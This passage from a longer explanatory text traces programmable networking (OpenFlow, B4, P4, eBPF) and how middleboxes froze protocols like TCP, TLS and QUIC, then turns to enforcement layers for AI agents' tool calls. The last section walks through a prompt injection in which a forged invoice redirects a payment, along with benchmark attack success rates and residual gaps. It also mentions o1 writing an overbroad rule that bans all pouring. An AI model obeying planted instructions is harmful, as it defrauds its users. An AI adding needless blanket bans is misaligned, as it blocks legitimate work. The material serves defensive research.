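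OpenFlow was programmable in a narrower sense than an active network. The program ran on the controller, and as Wetherall and Tennenhouse put it, "There was no code that was injected to switches". The switch only looked up entries, so it needed no sandbox or timer. Rules on several switches could still send a packet in a loop, a version of the bouncing capsule problem. But one controller held the rules for the whole network, so software could check them together for loops, which no ANTS node had enough information to do.

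### Why it spread

OpenFlow was cheap for equipment makers to add because their switches already had the necessary hardware. Feamster and colleagues note that a firmware upgrade, meaning new built-in software, was enough. HP and NEC were among the first to offer OpenFlow. The US government's GENI programme helped by paying for OpenFlow on university campuses.

The hardware market was changing too. Companies such as Broadcom sold "merchant" switching chips to anyone, so a firm could build a switch without designing its own chip. Broadcom had already begun to let customers program some of its chips' forwarding behaviour. Small manufacturers welcomed OpenFlow as a way to compete with the established ones.

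The largest buyers were data centre owners. *How the U.S. National Science Foundation Enabled Software-Defined Networking* (2025), a history by researchers the foundation had funded, reports that a typical data centre switch cost more than $20,000 and that a company like Google or Microsoft needed about 10,000 per site. Such a company could build its own switches for about $2,000 each. That would cut the cost per site from over $200 million to about $20 million, before paying the engineers who wrote the software. One team could write software for every site, so the largest companies gained most.

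The two accounts differ on the motive. Wetherall and Tennenhouse think the main driver was "(of course) economics, not programmability", while the 2025 history says that savings were welcome but "it was control they wanted". The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because a company that builds its own $2,000 switch has to control the software too, and it can't get that control while it buys closed switches. Still, the savings better explain why this happened in data centres first. Many other operators would have liked more control, but few could spread the cost of a programming team over tens of thousands of switches.

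Operator control alone cannot explain the success. The programmable switch model of the 1990s, which included the Pennsylvania researchers' active bridge, had also let operators load their own code, but hardly anyone deployed it. By 2010, operators could also buy cheap chips, and a few had their own programmers and new networks to build. Casado, McKeown and Shenker nearly concede this. They write that SDN was "perhaps the means" by which these companies took control, but that the companies' economic and intellectual power and the availability of cheap switches really made the difference.

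Even then, the established switch makers were not eager to offer a usable OpenFlow interface, and Nicira's business stalled. It got round them with a product for data centres that rent out computers to many customers, each of whom wants what looks like a private network with its own addresses and rules. Every server in such a data centre already runs a software switch that connects the customers' virtual machines. Nicira wrote Open vSwitch, a software switch that a controller could program, and used it to create the private networks on the servers without changing the physical switches.

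This approach, called network virtualization, became the first widely deployed use of SDN, and by 2019 VMware's version was a multi-billion-dollar business. It is an overlay, so one of SDN's biggest commercial successes came from programming the edge of the network, after the makers of the equipment inside it had declined to cooperate.

### Google's network between data centres

Google's B4 is an early example of SDN on long-distance links. After three years of use, it carried more traffic than Google's public-facing network (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, *B4*, 2013).

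Operators of long-distance networks usually keep their links only 30 to 40% full, to leave room for traffic diverted from a failed link. On Google's B4 network, links averaged 70%, and many ran at close to 100%. Google could run them this full because most of the traffic was bulk copying between data centres, which could wait. Central software collected the demand from each site, divided it among several paths and gave priority to urgent data such as copies of users' email. When a link failed, the bulk copies slowed down and the urgent traffic got through. Google built its own switches from off-the-shelf chips because no switch on the market gave a controller enough access.

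Jain and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain in efficiency over standard practice. The gain also depends on having traffic that can wait and on controlling the applications that send it, so it isn't due to SDN alone. Using a day's traffic data, they calculated that choosing paths centrally increased capacity by 14% on average over sending everything by the shortest route. They argue that the benefit is larger at busy times. For example, if an urgent copy takes up half a link for eight hours a week, moving it to another path improves average use by only 5% but can halve the capacity Google has to install.

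The critics' fear about controllers was partly justified. In tests, the failure of one control server caused no packet loss, because the switches kept their last instructions while a backup took over. But B4 also had one large outage. While moving equipment at the biggest site, someone gave a new switch the same ID as an existing one. The two switches sent out contradictory descriptions of the network, which the other switches passed on. Over 400 MB of messages piled up on the connection between the controllers and the switches. Routine messages confirming that links were working arrived too late, so switches marked working links as dead. Engineers restarted the controllers, but a hidden bug kept them from recovering under the load. The network recovered only after the engineers took all traffic off the site, turned off central path selection and restarted the controllers from scratch.

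Google could switch off path selection because it had kept ordinary routing running underneath, an arrangement its engineers called a "big red button".

B4 is good evidence that SDN can work at scale, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Google owned both ends of every connection and had only a few dozen sites. An ordinary Internet provider carries other people's traffic and can't postpone it.

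### What became of OpenFlow

In 2019, Wetherall and Tennenhouse wrote of "the juggernaut of SDN and OpenFlow". *Programmable Networks* (Atutxa, Franco and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European research network GÉANT, gives a less favourable account. It reports that the latest version of OpenFlow dates from 2015, that its use in working networks "has been limited", and that many equipment makers moved to their own interfaces. Among the well-known open-source controllers, Ryu no longer has maintainers and ONOS had its last long-term release in 2021, although OpenDaylight had a new release in November 2024.

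Atutxa and colleagues attribute the lack of new OpenFlow versions partly to maturity, since a finished protocol needs fewer changes. But equipment makers' return to proprietary interfaces is harder to count as a success, because OpenFlow was meant to provide a common interface.

The separation of control from forwarding has lasted better than the protocol. Large data centre owners now run their own switch software, such as SONiC and Meta's FBOSS, on chips from several makers. The Switch Abstraction Interface, a newer common interface, lets the same software work with different chips. The 2025 history, written by researchers about the results of their own work, claims that most large networks now run on control software written by their owners and operators, but it gives no count.

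### P4 and the end of Tofino

OpenFlow could match only the header fields that its designers listed. P4, a programming language introduced in 2014, lets the programmer define new ones. Suppose a company wants each packet to carry a number identifying the sender's department. A P4 program describes where that number sits in the packet, defines tables that match on it, and specifies how to reassemble the packet before sending it. A compiler turns the program into settings for the switch's chip.

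Tofino, from the start-up Barefoot Networks, was the best-known chip for P4. It processes packets in a series of stages that can each look up entries in tables and do simple arithmetic. *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (2026) puts its speed at up to 400 Gbit/s per port. Tofino ran programs at hardware speed, as Wetherall had hoped for in 1999, but only by severely limiting what they could do. *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (2025), a survey, calls such switches "quite limited as a platform for general computation" but still very attractive for security uses.

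Intel bought Barefoot in 2019 and stopped developing new Tofino chips in 2023. In August 2024, it gave customers until October 30 to place their last orders and until February 28, 2025 to take delivery (Intel, 2024).

In January 2025, Intel released Tofino's software as open source, and Chatterjee (2025), in *Intel's Tofino P4 Software is Now Open Source*, promised developers "access to the entire source code". A day later, Gall (2025), in *TOFINO is now open source !*, told fellow developers of RARE, GÉANT's free router software, that the release was "not exactly what we hoped". Citing an online discussion among P4 developers, he reported that it supported only a simulated Tofino and left out the software needed to run a real switch, so it could not replace Intel's development kit. RARE's main product combined its software with Tofino chips, and Atutxa and colleagues now call its future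 uncertain. These operators could program the switch as they liked, but they still depended on Intel to keep making it.

The P4 language is doing better than the Tofino chip. *2025 at a Glance and Looking Forward to 2026* (2026), the P4 project's annual review, reports that Cisco joined as a leading member in 2025 and that Xsight Labs has a new switch programmable in P4. Tofino and P4 also won a major networking systems award that year, after Intel had stopped selling the chip. Researchers were still using Tofino in 2026, for instance to generate artificial attack traffic for tests.

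P4's designers are also still working on a problem familiar from PLAN and SNAP. The language gained loops in 2024, and they have yet to decide whether it should require every loop to end or leave that to each device.

It is less clear that P4 puts operators in charge. Cisco (2025) told a P4 workshop that it was shipping P4-based switches and routers to companies, data centres, Internet providers and the largest cloud firms. In one of its examples, which resembles the department number above, the switch where a packet enters labels it with the sender's security group, and the switch where it leaves checks whether that group may contact the recipient's. But Cisco designed and sells this feature. Atutxa and colleagues point out that a maker can use a programmable chip purely for its own benefit, to release new features sooner, without giving customers access to it. Customers then still depend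 on the maker for new features, though they get them sooner.

### Programs on servers and network cards

Programmability has also grown in servers at the edge of the network. With eBPF, an administrator can load a small program into the core of a running Linux system. Linux first checks the program and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will finish and use only permitted memory. An eBPF program can inspect each packet as it arrives, before the rest of the system processes it. SURF, the Dutch research network, has used this to defend against floods of unwanted traffic.

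A server running eBPF is closer to a 1990s active node than an OpenFlow switch is, because it runs loaded code on passing packets and protects itself by restricting that code. But the server's owner decides what to load, so the server does not have to accept programs from strangers. Wetherall and Tennenhouse considered eBPF "proven effective" in 2019.

Network cards have become programmable too. A smart network card takes over work such as filtering or encryption from the server's main processor. A data processing unit combines general-purpose processors with specialised circuits, so it can work as a small computer of its own. AMD, Nvidia and Intel sell P4-programmable products, and Intel kept P4 in its network cards after dropping it from switches. A company can buy such a card for one server and benefit immediately, without replacing any router.

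### What never came back

Nobody revived the capsule as a general way to run a network. In today's programmable networks, the operator or the equipment maker supplies the code, rather than end users. Feamster and colleagues trace this change to the early 2000s, when researchers turned from innovation by end users to innovation "by and for network administrators".

The OpenFlow proposal left some room for users. In its example, a researcher called Amy tests a new routing method on the campus network. She can write rules for her own traffic, and for other traffic only if the administrator lets her. But her program runs on the controller under permissions that the administrator sets, and she is a specialist doing an experiment.

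In-band Network Telemetry, a standard from the P4 project, brought back a small part of what capsules did. A computer can put "telemetry instructions" in a packet's header to have each switch along its path record information such as the length of its queue. If a connection is losing packets, its owner can use these records to find out where. Wetherall's capsule that recorded the smallest packet limit along its path did a similar job. Unlike a capsule's sender, who wrote the program, the sender of a telemetry packet picks from a short list of requests that the operator has chosen to support.

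No one has revived the 1996 hope of loading new services onto many companies' networks at once, either. SDN spread largely because a data centre owner could adopt it without asking anyone else. Different companies' networks still need a shared protocol to connect to each other. Even inside Google, B4 used BGP to exchange routes with the data centres it connected.

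## How firewalls and other middleboxes spread, and how they froze protocols

Firewalls, like address translators, spread because a company could install one by itself and benefit immediately. By 2012, middleboxes were about as common in company networks as routers. Middleboxes made the Internet harder to change because many of them drop or alter traffic that their makers did not foresee.

### What companies bought

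*Making Middleboxes Someone Else's Problem* (Sherry, Hasan and colleagues, 2012) reported the first large academic survey of middleboxes, covering 57 company networks. Most respondents came through NANOG, a group of professional network operators, so the survey largely misses very small networks. The average network with more than 100,000 computers had 1,946 middleboxes and 2,850 routers, while the average one with fewer than 1,000 had 10.2 middleboxes and 7.3 routers. Besides firewalls and web proxies, companies had bought load balancers, which divide requests among several servers, and intrusion detection systems, which search traffic for signs of attack.

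All of the largest networks had spent over a million dollars on middlebox hardware in five years, while the median small network had spent between $5,000 and $50,000. Staffing added to the expense, since even a network with only tens of middleboxes typically needed a team of 6 to 25 people. The average network bought from 4.9 manufacturers and upgraded about every four years, and each new device required more training. One administrator, who wrote that "upgradability is very important to me", resented having to buy new equipment for features that a software upgrade could have added.

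Sherry and colleagues also asked administrators what most often made the devices fail. For firewalls, 67% named misconfiguration, 16% overload, and 16% physical or electrical faults. Misconfiguration also came first for proxies (63%) and intrusion detection systems (55%). These percentages reflect the administrators' impressions, not counts of failures. Most administrators in engineering roles estimated that they spent one to five hours a week on middlebox failures.

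The survey supports half of Tennenhouse and Wetherall's 1996 argument. They complained that every middlebox had its own ad hoc design, and sixteen years later companies were paying heavily for that variety. But companies kept buying separate boxes instead of demanding a common programmable platform. Central control like Ethane's might have prevented some of the misconfiguration. Sherry and colleagues instead proposed that companies send their traffic through middleboxes run by a cloud provider. In their tests with one large company's network, this could replace over 90% of the hardware and added an average delay of 1.1 milliseconds. Companies would no longer have to manage the devices, but they would not be able to program them.

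### How a device freezes a protocol

Researchers were worrying about ossification before anyone had measured what middleboxes did to new protocols. The National Research Council's *Looking Over the Fence at Networks* (2001) distinguished three kinds:

- Intellectual ossification is a narrowing of what researchers are willing to consider, because everything new has to be compatible with the existing Internet. The council asked whether a journal would still publish a paper on NETBLT, an older protocol that controlled its sending rate differently from TCP.
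- Infrastructure ossification is researchers' lack of influence over the equipment that businesses install in the core of the network. The council's example was multicast.
- System ossification is the result of forcing solutions into a design that has no room for them, which makes the whole more fragile. The example was address translation, which violates the architecture's assumptions about what an address means.

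Multicast is a debatable example, since providers already had it on their routers and had switched it off. Address translators fit the council's description better, and they belong to the class of devices that later did most to freeze protocols. The freezing usually happens in five steps:

1. A protocol has a field that could hold many values, but for years nearly all traffic uses the same few.
2. The maker of a firewall or proxy writes software that inspects this field and treats the familiar values as the only valid ones.
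3. The protocol's designers introduce a new value, which the standard has always allowed.
4. The device drops the packet or breaks the connection.
5. Users find that a website fails in the new browser and works in the old one, so they blame the browser. Its maker withdraws the change, or disguises it as something the device will accept.

In October 2016, Google changed one bit in an unencrypted part of the packet header of QUIC, its replacement for TCP. One type of firewall recognised QUIC by the first few bits of that header, and after the change it let the opening packets through and blocked the rest. Google's software was meant to fall back to TCP if QUIC failed, but it did not recognise this pattern as a failure, so some users could not connect at all. Google reversed the change and waited while the firewall's maker updated its product. Any checkpoint that reads a format its maker does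 not control can delay changes to that format in the same way, including one that reads AI agents' tool calls.

Browsers used to get around such failures by retrying with an older version of the protocol. This kept websites working, but an attacker who could block the first attempt could make the browser use an old version with known weaknesses, as the POODLE attack did in 2014. Disguising the new version avoids this danger because the first attempt succeeds.

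### What still gets through TCP

TCP numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can put them in order and acknowledge what has arrived. Its designers left space in the header for options so that later engineers could add functions. A computer that doesn't recognise an option ignores it.

Honda, Nishida and colleagues (2011), in *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?*, tested whether TCP options still worked. Between September 2010 and April 2011, they and volunteers ran a test program in 142 access networks in 24 countries. The program exchanged unusual packets with a server on a network without middleboxes and compared what one side had sent with what the other received. They repeated the tests on three port numbers, which identify the application a packet is for: 80 for ordinary web traffic, 443 for encrypted web traffic, and 34343, which has no assigned use.

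| Share of paths on which a device | Port 80 | Port 443 | Port 34343 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed an unknown option from the opening packets | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| Changed TCP's sequence numbers | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| Interfered when an acknowledgment ran ahead of the data | 28% | 26% | 24% |

At least a quarter of the paths interfered with TCP beyond basic firewalling. Most of the volunteers came from the IETF community and research projects, so the networks are not a random sample. No path dropped a packet because it carried an unknown option. Some devices removed the option but passed the packet on, so the two computers could fall back to ordinary TCP. Honda and colleagues concluded that engineers could still extend TCP, though only within tight limits.

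Some of the interference had a sensible purpose. Many computers used to start their sequence numbers at predictable values, which helped attackers insert forged packets into a connection, so some firewalls replace the numbers with more random ones. This protects ordinary TCP but breaks any extension that includes a sequence number in an option. On port 443, half of the 14 paths that changed sequence numbers let unknown options through. On these paths, two computers could agree to use such an extension, which would then fail.

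The designers of Multipath TCP had to work around all this. Multipath TCP lets a phone use Wi-Fi and the mobile network for the same connection. Each path has its own unbroken byte numbering, and an option tells the receiver where the data belongs in the whole. If the two paths shared one numbering, a device on the Wi-Fi path would see gaps wherever bytes had gone over the mobile network, and some devices stop traffic with gaps. The option counts from the start of the connection, in case a firewall has changed the numbers, and includes a checksum, in case an address translator has altered the contents. If the options don't get through, the connection continues as ordinary TCP. Honda and colleagues report that most changes to the design over a couple of years were meant to accommodate middleboxes.

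The effort seems to have worked. *A Longitudinal View at the Adoption of Multipath TCP* (2022) reports that on IPv4, middleboxes affected only nine of the tested servers on port 80 and seven on port 443, in every case by removing the Multipath TCP option from the opening packet. On IPv6, the number of servers with genuine support rose from around 30 to nearly 1,200 on each port in about a year. But the test covered only servers that had answered with the option at least once in the previous three months. It would have missed any server behind a device that always removed the option, so it probably understates the interference.

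### How TLS 1.3 came to look like TLS 1.2

Most web traffic uses HTTPS, which is HTTP encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS). A connection begins with a handshake, in which the browser sends a ClientHello message listing the versions and encryption methods it supports, and the server picks from the list. This gave TLS a way to introduce new versions. A server that supported only version 1.2 was supposed to answer a request for 1.3 by offering 1.2, but some servers broke off the connection instead. Some middleboxes also failed when both ends supported 1.3, because the rest of the handshake differed from earlier versions.

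The finished standard, published in 2018, disguises the new version in several ways:

- The old version field says 1.2, and the browser puts the real list of versions in an extension, which older servers ignore.
- The browser sends a session number, which 1.3 does not need, and the server repeats it. In 1.2, this meant that the two were resuming an earlier session.
- Each side can send a message that in 1.2 announced the switch to encryption. In 1.3 it does nothing, and the receiver discards it.

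TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate, the document that proves its identity, which some devices had previously read. Imitating a resumed session helps because a server resuming a TLS 1.2 session doesn't send its certificate again, so a missing certificate shouldn't cause these devices to reject the connection.

The disguise made the protocol more complicated, and new software still has to send fields that have lost their original function.

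### Opening messages that no longer fit in one packet

The disguise did not help when the ClientHello itself had to grow. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the method that browsers and servers have long used to agree on a secret key, so browsers now combine it with ML-KEM, a newer method designed to resist such a computer. The browser's contribution to the key, called a key share, grows from 32 bytes to 1,216. A packet usually holds at most about 1,500 bytes, so a ClientHello with the larger key share needs a second packet.

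The TLS standard has always allowed this, but it used to be so rare that many programmers assumed it never happened. *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for PQ Compatibility* (Ahmad, 2025) describes servers that read from the connection only once, mistake the first part of the ClientHello for the whole message, and close the connection. Middleboxes and load balancers can make the same mistake.

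Google and Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, found the problem in a joint experiment in 2018, when connections broke for a small but significant fraction of users. Google then contacted the makers of incompatible products, and Chrome did not turn on the new method by default on desktop computers until March 2024. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) estimates that Chrome would have started the wider rollout about five years earlier without this problem. That may overstate the effect of ossification, since the US standards agency chose ML-KEM only in 2022 and published the final standard in August 2024. Any delay still matters, because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. By late October 2025, most human traffic through Cloudflare used the new protection.

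Cloudflare also connects to its customers' own servers, called origins. An earlier study found that 0.34% of the origins it scanned failed when the large key share came first. In October 2025, Cloudflare reported that sending it first would break 0.05% of connections, or five million in every ten billion, which it considered too many. The first figure counts servers and the second counts connections, so the lower number does not show an improvement. Cloudflare therefore sent the small key share first and indicated that it also supported the new method. An origin that supported the method could then ask for the large key share, which added a round trip.

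By 2026, Cloudflare was testing each origin separately. *Automatic Key Exchange* (Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit) describes a daily scan that offers an origin one method at a time. If the origin can handle the large key share, Cloudflare starts sending it first on a small fraction of the traffic and reverts if problems appear. The scan had set preferences for well over a million domains, of which about 33% received the large key share first and 64% kept the old one. Support for the new method had grown from 0.5% of all the origins Cloudflare connects to in 2023 to 12.8%.

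Testing every destination in advance is a good way to avoid breaking connections. Cloudflare can do this because it makes its own connections to the origin servers, so it can test the route that the traffic will take. Few others can, since a browser maker, for example, cannot test every route between its users and every website.

Certificates also need new signatures, and this next change will be larger. Replacing all the signatures with the default choice would add about 15 kB to a handshake. When Cloudflare artificially enlarged certificates in 2021, some browsers or middleboxes failed once the total passed 10 kB.

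### Devices that open encrypted connections

A firewall cannot search an encrypted web page for malicious software, so many companies buy products that decrypt the traffic. When an employee's browser connects to a bank, the product answers in the bank's place. It creates a certificate with the bank's name and signs it with a key that the company has set up its employees' computers to trust. The browser accepts the certificate, and the product opens a second encrypted connection to the real bank and reads the traffic that passes between them. Antivirus programs can do the same on the user's own computer.

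Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, showed how a website can detect that a connection has been intercepted. Each browser sends the website its name and version, and writes its ClientHello in a characteristic way. If the name sent is Firefox but the ClientHello lists features in an order that Firefox never uses, something has intercepted the connection. The method misses products that closely copy the browser's ClientHello, so its counts of intercepted connections are probably too low.

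They applied it to nearly eight billion handshakes at three services over a week, and graded the security of each intercepted connection against what the browser alone would have offered.

| Service | Share of connections intercepted | Share of those made less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox's update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| A set of popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, US traffic | 10.9% | 54% |

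Interception made some older browsers more secure, but the gain was modest compared with the harm to others. Between 10% and 40% of the intercepted connections offered encryption methods that researchers had already broken, so an attacker on the route could have decrypted them. Middleboxes were responsible for many of the worst cases. Of the connections they intercepted, 62% became less secure and 58% had severe weaknesses.

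Durumeric and colleagues then tested 12 corporate middleboxes and found that 11, with their default settings, exposed connections to known attacks. Five had severe faults, such as failing to check the website's certificate properly. Some makers had made mistakes in writing their own versions of TLS, and others had shipped software libraries that were years out of date.

These tests date from early 2016, and the makers may have fixed the faults since. The results show that inspection weakened protection, but they don't show successful attacks or include the attacks that inspection stopped. A company might reasonably accept slightly weaker encryption if inspection catches a lot of malicious software. Failing to check the bank's certificate is much harder to justify, because the browser sees only the company's substitute certificate and can no longer check the bank's itself. The employee therefore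 gets no warning if an impostor is answering for the bank.

### How designers keep a protocol changeable

Protocol designers now try to stop devices from depending on details that may change, sometimes by deliberately sending meaningless values. David Benjamin of Google developed this method for TLS under the name GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility), and the IETF published it as RFC 8701 in 2020. The standard reserves sixteen numbers that will never stand for a real encryption method or extension. A browser picks some of them at random and adds them to the lists in its ClientHello. A correct server ignores them, as it should any unknown value, and a faulty one fails immediately.

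GREASE therefore exposes the fault the first time a manufacturer tests the product with a current browser. The manufacturer then has to fix it, because customers will blame the newly installed product for the failure. Without GREASE, a manufacturer can sell a faulty product for years before anyone introduces a new value, and by then thousands of customers depend on it.

A manufacturer could defeat GREASE by programming its device to ignore exactly those sixteen numbers. RFC 8701 forbids this, but nobody enforces the rule. GREASE also tests only what it varies. It adds a few unknown values but leaves the ClientHello small enough to fit in one packet, so it could not reveal the devices that later failed on large key shares.

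RFC 9170, published in 2021 by the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the Internet's technical design, advises designers to use a protocol's extension points regularly for real functions. Programmers add new header fields to email and the web all the time, for example, so software that failed on an unknown field would soon cause complaints. The designers of DNS, the Internet's system for looking up names, allowed for new types of record, but people added them so seldom that much software could not handle them, and many applications put their data into a general-purpose text record instead. TCP options have a similar history. When Honda and colleagues ran their tests, the newest option in common use dated from 1996, before almost all middleboxes existed.

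Regular use works best when people keep wanting new extensions. A protocol that already does its job well may not need a new extension for ten years, and GREASE is a reasonable substitute in the meantime.

The designers of QUIC took a more drastic approach and hid the protocol from the network. TCP sends its sequence numbers, acknowledgments and options unencrypted, and the devices in the 2011 tests were reading and rewriting them. QUIC encrypts the equivalent information and lets the receiver detect any change. It also hides the packet number by combining it with a mask, which the sender computes from a secret key and a sample of the packet's encrypted contents. The mask changes with every packet, so a device cannot find a pattern to rely on.

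A few things remain visible, including the addresses, the ports, a connection identifier and, in the opening packets, the version of QUIC. A separate standard lists the features that every future version will keep, so that makers of middleboxes know what they can safely depend on. The rest can change without devices on the path detecting the change.

### What operators lose

Encryption protects users' privacy and lets the protocol keep changing, but it also hides information that network operators use. Attackers can also hide malicious software in encrypted traffic, which is why companies began to inspect it. *mdTLS* (2023) notes that these inspection devices have themselves become targets. It is one of several proposals for "middlebox-aware" TLS, which makes the inspecting device visible to the browser and the server instead of hiding it from them.

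TLS 1.3 also ended a form of passive inspection. One older method of agreeing on a key let anyone with the server's private key decrypt recordings of its traffic. Banks used this inside their own data centres to detect fraud and find faults without placing a device in the middle of every connection. The IETF removed the method because a thief who stole the key could decrypt years of recorded traffic. In 2016, a banking industry group asked the IETF to keep it, and the IETF refused. The European standards body ETSI later published a variant of TLS 1.3 in which a server reuses a key so that the operator's monitoring equipment can still decrypt the traffic.

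Defenders of encryption reply that a company can inspect traffic on its own computers, where it is already decrypted. This works in principle, but a company cannot install inspection software on every visitor's phone or every printer. The software may also be no better than a middlebox. Durumeric and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 antivirus and similar products they tested reduced the security of connections, and half introduced severe weaknesses.

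Finding faults has also become harder. An engineer partway along a TCP connection can watch the sequence numbers and acknowledgments to see whether packets are getting lost before or after that point. QUIC hides both, and its designers offered a single visible bit, the spin bit, as a partial replacement. The two ends flip it once per round trip, so an observer can measure the delay by timing the flips, but not see where packets are lost. The bit is optional, and even software that supports it must leave it off on at least one connection in sixteen, so that users who turn it off for privacy do not stand out.

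QUIC creates a further problem for devices that keep a record of each connection. They identify a connection by its two addresses, two ports and protocol, but a phone using QUIC can move from Wi-Fi to the mobile network without reconnecting. A firewall or load balancer then receives packets from the middle of a connection it has no record of. *QASM* (2026) proposes a way for such devices to recognise the connection after the move. QUIC's designers deliberately made this difficult for outsiders by having the phone switch to a new connection identifier when it moves, because otherwise anyone watching both networks could follow its user from one to the other.

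Administrators who cannot accept these losses can block QUIC. Browsers then fall back to TCP, which the company's devices can inspect. Because websites still support TCP, a company can block QUIC without cutting its employees off from the web.

Some engineers are looking for middleboxes that help QUIC traffic without freezing the protocol. *PEMI* (2026) describes a device that reduces the effects of packet loss and congestion, a task well suited to a device inside the network. Its design follows two rules: recognise as little of the protocol's format as possible, and do nothing destructive to the traffic. It therefore also works with a version of QUIC that uses several paths at once, whereas an earlier system that edited QUIC's contents would need changes to do so. A firewall can follow the first rule only in part and cannot follow the second, because it has to understand traffic well enough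 to judge it and has to drop the traffic it rejects.

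## How enforcement layers for AI agents work

An enforcement layer for AI agents has more information than a firewall, because a tool call names the tool and labels each value. A request to pay a bill might read `pay(account="4471", amount=840)`. A short program can check the account and amount against written rules, and the result does not depend on how the agent arrived at the request.

### One payment through the layer

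Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Invoices arrive by email, and the agent reads them and pays them through a tool connected to the company's bank. The finance department has written this policy:

- The agent may read invoices and the list of approved suppliers.
- It may pay an approved supplier up to $2,000, using the account number on the list.
- It needs the finance manager's approval to pay an approved supplier more than $2,000.
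- It may email suppliers, but the layer first removes any bank account numbers from the message.
- It may do nothing else.

When the agent tries to make a payment, the following happens:

1. The agent's software hands the call to the layer instead of the bank. The layer may be part of the agent's own program or run separately, but the agent must have no other route to the bank.
2. The layer establishes which agent made the request and which employee it is working for.
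3. It looks up the rules for the payment tool and fills in the account and the amount from the request.
4. It allows the call, changes it, blocks it, or holds it until a person has decided.
5. It records the request, the rule it applied and the result, so that the company can later find out what happened.

The sidecar that Tran and colleagues propose has the same four options, and its way of changing a message is to redact part of it. Here are three requests under the finance department's policy:

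| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $840 to a printing firm's listed account | Allow | The firm is approved and the amount is under the limit |
| Pay $6,500 to the same account | Ask the finance manager | The amount is over the limit |
| Pay $1,900 to an account number found in an invoice | Block | The account is not on the list |

The blocked request came from a prompt injection. Someone had sent an invoice in the printing firm's name and added in tiny type that the firm had changed banks, and the agent used the new account number. The layer only had to compare that number with the list, so it didn't need to detect the trick. It then sent the agent an error message so that the agent could carry on with the other invoices.

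Identifying the agent would not have stopped this payment, because the right agent was working for the right employee. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway that checks identities, acknowledges that a planted instruction carries the same identity as the real user. Identity checks do help against impersonation. In nine test scenarios, checking who was behind each message blocked five cases that rules about the values in a call could not have told apart from the owner's normal use.

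### What a list of approved payees can stop

Researchers often test enforcement layers on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging software. It plants an attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads, then measures the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It also measures how many of the ordinary tasks the agent completes, because a layer could stop every attack by blocking everything, but the agent would then be useless.

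*NOMOS* (2026) presents a compiler that turns a written policy into checks on an agent's tool calls. Without the checks, 46.5% of the banking attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against one model and 44.1% against another. With them, both rates fell to zero. But planted instructions still diverted some payments to the user's existing payees, which the benchmark did not count as successful attacks.

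The invoice policy has the same gap. If a planted instruction makes the agent send the caterer's payment to the printing firm, the layer allows the transfer because the firm is an approved supplier. The finance department could add a rule that the receiving account must belong to the supplier named on the invoice. The layer would then have to read the invoice, which an attacker may have written.

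Newer models resist most of the benchmark's attacks on their own, which leaves an enforcement layer little to improve. *aiAuthZ* reports a banking test of two models from 2026, with 20 attacks in each condition. No attack succeeded against either model, even without the gateway. The gateway, which had a list of known payees, still blocked seven calls that the attacker had prompted the models to make. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. Without any layer, none succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1.

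Large reductions measured on models from 2024 and 2025 therefore overstate how much a layer adds to a current model on the same attacks. This does not mean that current models are safe without a layer, because AgentDojo's attacks are public and mostly fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that in large tests where attackers adapted to their target, the attackers broke every leading model included.

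### Rules with triggers

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing rules by hand. Each rule names the event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. The rule on large payments might look like this:

```
rule @large_payment
trigger pay
check amount_over_2000
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A programmer has to write `amount_over_2000` separately, as a short Python function. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or make the language model reconsider its plan. The last option is a model-based check, while the others are deterministic if the condition is deterministic. AgentSpec allows any action that no rule catches, so an agent can still use a tool that nobody thought of. The last line of the invoice policy instead forbids whatever the other lines do not allow.

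Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec with openly dangerous instructions rather than prompt injection, so it has no attack success rate to compare with the others. They gave a code-writing agent 750 of these instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules caught 333 of them, or 79%. The rules caught nothing in two categories, where the agent's code did not contain the fault the instructions asked for. Without those categories the share is 91%, consistent with the figure of over 90% that Wang and colleagues report. People who reviewed the 333 programs judged 58 harmless and let them run.

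In a second test, an agent controlled a household robot. With AgentSpec, it carried out none of the dangerous tasks and still completed 54.26% of the safe ones, compared with 58.62% without it. Wang and colleagues had written the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the dangers, so the results show how well rules work against dangers the rule writer already knows about.

They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in cases it had not seen. Some rules were too narrow, covering only the files named in the examples, and others were too broad. When the researchers asked for a rule against pouring liquids unsafely, the model banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a houseplant.

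### Permissions for one task at a time

A general agent does too many different jobs for anyone to write rules for each. An office agent needs to send email to update a colleague, but not to summarise the inbox. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model draft a policy for each task, as Sapien does, while a fixed program enforces it. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions, such as when an email is addressed to a particular recipient. Rules that forbid take precedence over rules that allow, and Progent blocks any tool call that no rule covers.

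The first draft of a policy is often too narrow, because some of the permissions an agent needs become clear only as it works. If an employee asks it to pay this week's invoices, the agent at first needs permission only to search the email. Once it has found a printing firm's invoice, it also needs permission to pay the firm. Progent lets the model propose a new policy after a step, but by then the model may have read an attacker's text.

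Progent's safeguard is to compare the new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

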